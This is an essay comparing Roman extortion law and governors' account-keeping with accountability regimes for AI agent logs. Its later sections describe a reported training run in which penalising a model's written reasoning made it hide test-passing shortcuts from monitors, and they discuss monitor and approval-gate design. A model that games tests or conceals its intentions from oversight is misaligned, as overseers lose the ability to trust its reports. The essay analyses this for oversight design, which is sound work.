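Passwords alone cannot protect the second record either, because its writer may agree to change it. The tax company's directors removed its letters for Verres. A second writer can guard against this by giving someone else a checkpoint of its record as soon as it makes each entry. If the company had done the equivalent with Canuleius's lists, its directors could still have destroyed them, but they could not have hidden that something was missing.

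## Who checks the record and what follows

Having two records is useful only if someone compares them and can act on the result. Rome had no public prosecutor, so it relied on private citizens to do both with a governor's accounts.

### Prosecutors, jurors and penalties

A citizen who wanted to prosecute a former governor applied to the praetor in charge of the extortion court, and rival applicants had to argue for the right to bring the case. According to a letter of October 54 BC in *Cicero's Letters to and from his brother Quintus, Book 3*, four men were competing to prosecute Aulus Gabinius, who had just returned from governing Syria. Cato, the former quaestor of the treasury, was the praetor who heard them. A successful prosecution could establish a young politician's reputation. *Repetundae* notes that an earlier law, the Servilian law of about 100 BC, also rewarded provincials by granting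 Roman citizenship to a person whose complaint led to a conviction.

By then senators no longer controlled the juries. A law of 70 BC, the year of Verres's trial, had divided the seats among senators, knights and a third group of wealthy citizens, the *tribuni aerarii*. According to the jurist Venuleius Saturninus, the Julian law also made it an offence to take money for accusing someone or declining to, or for testifying or keeping silent.

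A convicted governor had to repay what he had taken, and the jurors assessed the sum after the verdict. According to *Repetundae*, he also lost his rank and could no longer be a senator, judge or witness, but Caesar's law dropped exile as a penalty. Many convicted men went into exile anyway, and the historian Theodor Mommsen thought they left because they could not pay. Sherwin-White (1949), in *Poena legis repetundarum*, sets out two objections. Cicero twice states that successive laws made the penalties heavier, and he regularly speaks as if the defendant's *caput*, his life or his standing as a citizen, were at stake. These objections are not decisive, because an advocate might well talk like that to move a jury.

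Accounts would have been most useful when the jurors assessed damages. But Cicero remarked in his defence of Cluentius in 66 BC that jurors paid less attention at this stage, because they thought their work was over once they had judged the defendant.

Caesar's law probably did not at first cover the men who wrote the accounts. Pietrini concludes that it originally applied only to magistrates and senators. Within about five years some senators wanted to extend it to prefects, scribes and the rest of a governor's staff, and later jurists did treat the staff as liable. In 50 BC a prosecutor could have charged Cicero over the accounts from Cilicia, but probably not the scribe or the banker who drew them up.

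### The trials of Gabinius

Gabinius was one of the best-known men convicted under the Julian law. As governor of Syria he had marched into Egypt and put King Ptolemy Auletes back on the throne. Dio writes that he did it for a bribe and on Pompey's orders, although the Romans had voted against helping the king (*Roman History*, 39.55). In the autumn of 54 BC Gabinius was tried in three courts on charges of treason, extortion and electoral bribery, according to Sáry (2022), *The Criminal Trials against Aulus Gabinius*.

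The treason court acquitted Gabinius. Cicero, who had given evidence against him, blamed a stupid prosecutor, pressure from Pompey and corrupt judges. Dio reports in *Roman History, 39.63* that the people nearly killed the jurors. Pompey then persuaded Cicero to defend Gabinius in the extortion court, which convicted him. According to Dio, Gabinius lost because the new jurors feared the people and because he expected to win again and had spent too little on bribes. He went into exile, and the third charge lapsed.

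Dio wrote more than two centuries later and could hardly have known what the jurors were thinking. Cicero's complaint about the first trial is contemporary, though. Neither man suggests that anyone's accounts decided the result.

The people of Syria might have judged Gabinius differently. Williams argues in a dissertation on his career that his government helped the provincials and hurt the tax contractors. Gabinius could still have been guilty of taking the king's money. But if Williams is right, the extortion court ruined a governor whom many provincials had reason to prefer to his predecessors.

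Gabinius did not pay all the damages. The law allowed the court to pursue money that had passed to other people, so Gaius Rabirius Postumus, a knight who had managed the king's finances, stood trial next. In *The Speech of M. T. Cicero in Defence of Caius Rabirius Postumus*, Cicero tells the jurors that when courts assessed damages, they had named such recipients only on the evidence of witnesses, private account books or the accounts of cities. He does not mention a governor's deposited accounts, but this is weak evidence that nobody used them, because a governor who took a bribe was unlikely to record who had handled it.

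### Whether anyone used the deposited accounts

No surviving record seems to show a prosecutor using the copies left in a province at a trial after 59 BC. Few speeches from these trials survive, so prosecutors could easily have used the copies without any evidence of it reaching us.

One case suggests that prosecutors did not always check the record. Marcus Scaurus, who had prosecuted Dolabella, stood trial in 54 BC over his own governorship of Sardinia. The ancient commentator Asconius reports that the prosecutors were given thirty days to collect evidence on the island but never went. They said they feared that Scaurus would meanwhile use the money he had taken to buy the consulship and escape trial. The jury acquitted him. The prosecutors could not check the copies in Sardinian cities from Rome, although the treasury's copy would have been close by.

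About 150 years later, a governor's own records did help to convict people, but those records were private. The people of Baetica, in southern Spain, accused their former governor Caecilius Classicus of extortion. Pliny the Younger, who represented them, writes that Classicus had left a list, in his own handwriting, of what he had received for each piece of business and each lawsuit.

It is hard to tell whether Caesar's law restrained governors. According to an older judgement in Famous Trials' *The Trial of Gaius Verres*, governors returning in Cicero's time almost expected to be indicted. That may have frightened some of them, but a governor who expects a trial whatever he does also has a reason to steal enough to pay for it. Cicero claimed that Verres had planned his three years in Sicily this way, with one year's profits for himself, one year's for his advocates and the richest year's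 for the jurors.

Cicero's year in Cilicia is slightly better evidence for the law. He boasted to Atticus that he had not demanded from the provincials even what the Julian law allowed him. He evidently knew the limits and wanted credit for taking less than they allowed, but he would probably have behaved much the same without them.

### Punishing people who altered records

Roman law came to punish tampering with public records. The rules survive in book 48, title 13 of the *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of extracts from the jurists. That title deals with a Julian law on embezzling public funds (*peculatus*). The jurist Venuleius writes that the law covered anyone who erased or added an entry in the public records. Marcian writes that it covered anyone who entered less in them than a sale or lease had brought in. Paulus cites a senate decree against letting people inspect or copy public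 records without permission from the official in charge.

The penalty for embezzlement was at first banishment and later deportation with loss of all property. A prosecutor had five years to bring the case.

Read literally, these rules would have made it an offence for Cato to erase the remission of a debt, and the clerks who let his slaves copy the treasury's transactions would have needed permission. But the rules may be later than Cato. Amielańczyk (2012), in *Peculatus*, thinks Augustus probably passed the law in 8 BC, though it may have been Caesar's. He also doubts that the original law dealt with records and suspects the senate added those rules.

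On his reading, the law at first protected only Rome's own money, and the emperors Trajan and Hadrian extended it to other cities in the second century AD. If the rules on records had the same limit, they could not have been used before then to punish a clerk in Laodicea who altered a governor's deposited accounts.

The law of forgery protected documents better than it protected the truth of their contents. Paulus counted it as forgery to imitate someone's handwriting, or to leave something out when copying accounts, but not to put a false figure into an account. Under this definition, a governor who lied in his own books was not a forger, though he might have been guilty of embezzlement.

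A related rule favoured governors who made honest entries. If a governor leaving his province declared to the treasury how much public money he still held, and then kept it, the jurist Labeo treated him as an ordinary debtor for a year. After that, the money counted as an unlawfully retained balance.

### Whom a penalty can deter

Unlike a Roman governor, who could lose his fortune, his seat in the Senate and his family's good name, an AI agent has none of these to lose, and it may start each task with no memory of the one before. It is unclear whether the prospect of being shut down or retrained would deter it. Retraining alters the agent itself, so developers can use it to change the agent's behaviour whether or not the agent anticipates it.

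Fines, lawsuits and lost contracts affect the organisations behind an agent. Roman prosecutors also turned to other people when they could not punish the main defendant. Classicus died before his trial was over, and Pietrini notes that the Baeticans also denounced his associates and assistants. The Julian law allowed claims against a governor's heirs within a year of his death.

The operator decides what the agent may do, which harness records it and who holds copies of the log, so penalties for bad records belong mainly with the operator. Without them, operators would have little reason to keep the recorder out of the agent's reach. But an operator can't easily detect that a model tends to misreport its own work. The developer is better placed to find and correct that, and would have less reason to train models to report honestly if only the operator were penalized.

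Dividing responsibility also lets each side blame the other. Cicero blamed his scribe and Rufus's relative for the error of 100,000 sesterces, and an operator could just as easily blame the model. Whoever sets the penalties should therefore decide beforehand which organisation is responsible for which part of the record.

### When the log is missing

If a log is missing, either the operator or the people relying on the log must bear the uncertainty about what the agent did. Treating a missing log as proof of a violation removes the reason to destroy one, but it also punishes operators who lose logs by accident.

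Suppose 1,000 firms run agents, 50 of them broke a rule last month, and 2% of logs disappear by accident. Suppose also that every guilty firm destroys its log if there is no penalty for doing so.

| | A missing log costs nothing | A missing log counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty firms with no log | 50 | 1 |
| Innocent firms with no log | 19 | 19 |
| Guilty firms with a log to inspect | 0 | 49 |
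| Innocent share of firms with no log | 28% | 95% |

The strict rule works in that an auditor can now inspect the logs of 49 guilty firms. But nearly all the firms it punishes for a missing log are innocent, because the guilty ones have stopped destroying theirs. The same rule would have treated Cato as a thief because he lost both of his account books on the way home from Cyprus.

A separate fine for losing a log can be smaller than the penalty for a violation. Suppose a violation costs a firm €100,000, and an intact log leads to that penalty 40% of the time. A guilty firm that keeps its log can expect to lose 0.4 × €100,000 = €40,000, so a fine slightly above €40,000 makes destroying the log more expensive than keeping it. An innocent firm whose server failed then pays less than half of what the strict rule would cost it. But a guilty firm that has read its own log may know that the evidence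 is overwhelming. Its chance of being penalized is closer to 100%, so the fine needed to deter it is closer to €100,000.

If lost evidence carries a separate fine, the operator pays for the loss, and the auditor can still call a claim undecidable, in Zhao's sense, rather than pretend to know what happened. Sulla's law apparently took a similar approach by making failure to deliver accounts an offence in its own right.

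The operator, unlike a customer, can also prevent most accidental losses by keeping a second copy with an outside custodian. If the firm and the custodian each lose 2% of their copies independently, both copies of a record disappear only 0.04% of the time, so the fine would fall mostly on firms that kept the only copy. The fine would not help when an email was never logged, because the log would look complete and nobody would have a reason to impose the fine.

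### A penalty that changed the record

If penalties depend on the content of a record, its writer can avoid them by writing something else. In October 2026 Google reported a case of this in a model's training.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

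Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who relied on the 61% drop would have thought the model was improving.

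In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This comparison does not show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, which could have come from the rest of the training. The run was small and separate from any production model.

Google's result fits earlier evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning could expose cheating far better than watching only its actions and outputs. That makes it tempting to penalise what the reasoning reveals. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that after such training, observers may miss misbehaviour, or mistake it for an honest error because the reasoning left out the intention.

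The comparison between written reasoning and a log of actions is limited because outsiders can check many of the log's entries against records kept by others, such as banks and mail providers. They have no second record of what the model was thinking, only the reasoning it wrote itself. Training a model to avoid certain words can change that reasoning, but it does not remove a payment from the bank's books.

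The result applies more directly to the parts of a log that the agent supplies, such as its explanations and its reports of what it checked. People may react to penalties similarly. An operator who is penalized for every violation in its own log has a reason to record less, or to describe violations as something else, as Cicero accused Piso of doing with the gold. Penalties are therefore safer when based on a second writer's record. Lower penalties for self-reported violations would also help, much as Labeo's rule gave a year's grace to a governor who declared what he owed.

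### Reviewing a year or a minute

Verres governed Sicily for three years before a court heard the case against him. That delay was bearable because the harm was stolen money, and a court could at least order repayment. But if an AI agent emails a confidential contract to a stranger, a court can't undo the disclosure, however quickly it acts.

If a person needs a minute to check each action, it takes 50 people to keep up with an agent that takes 50 actions a minute. But if only 30 of its 3,000 actions in an hour are payments, deletions or emails to outsiders, the harness can hold those 30 until someone approves them, and one person can check them all in half an hour.

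An automatic monitor could read the other 2,970 as they happen. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 30 false alarms an hour, and checking those would take up the rest of that person's time.

A governor was immune from prosecution while in office, but an agent has no such protection. If a monitor catches a wrong payment, the operator can stop the agent within a minute and search the log for similar payments.
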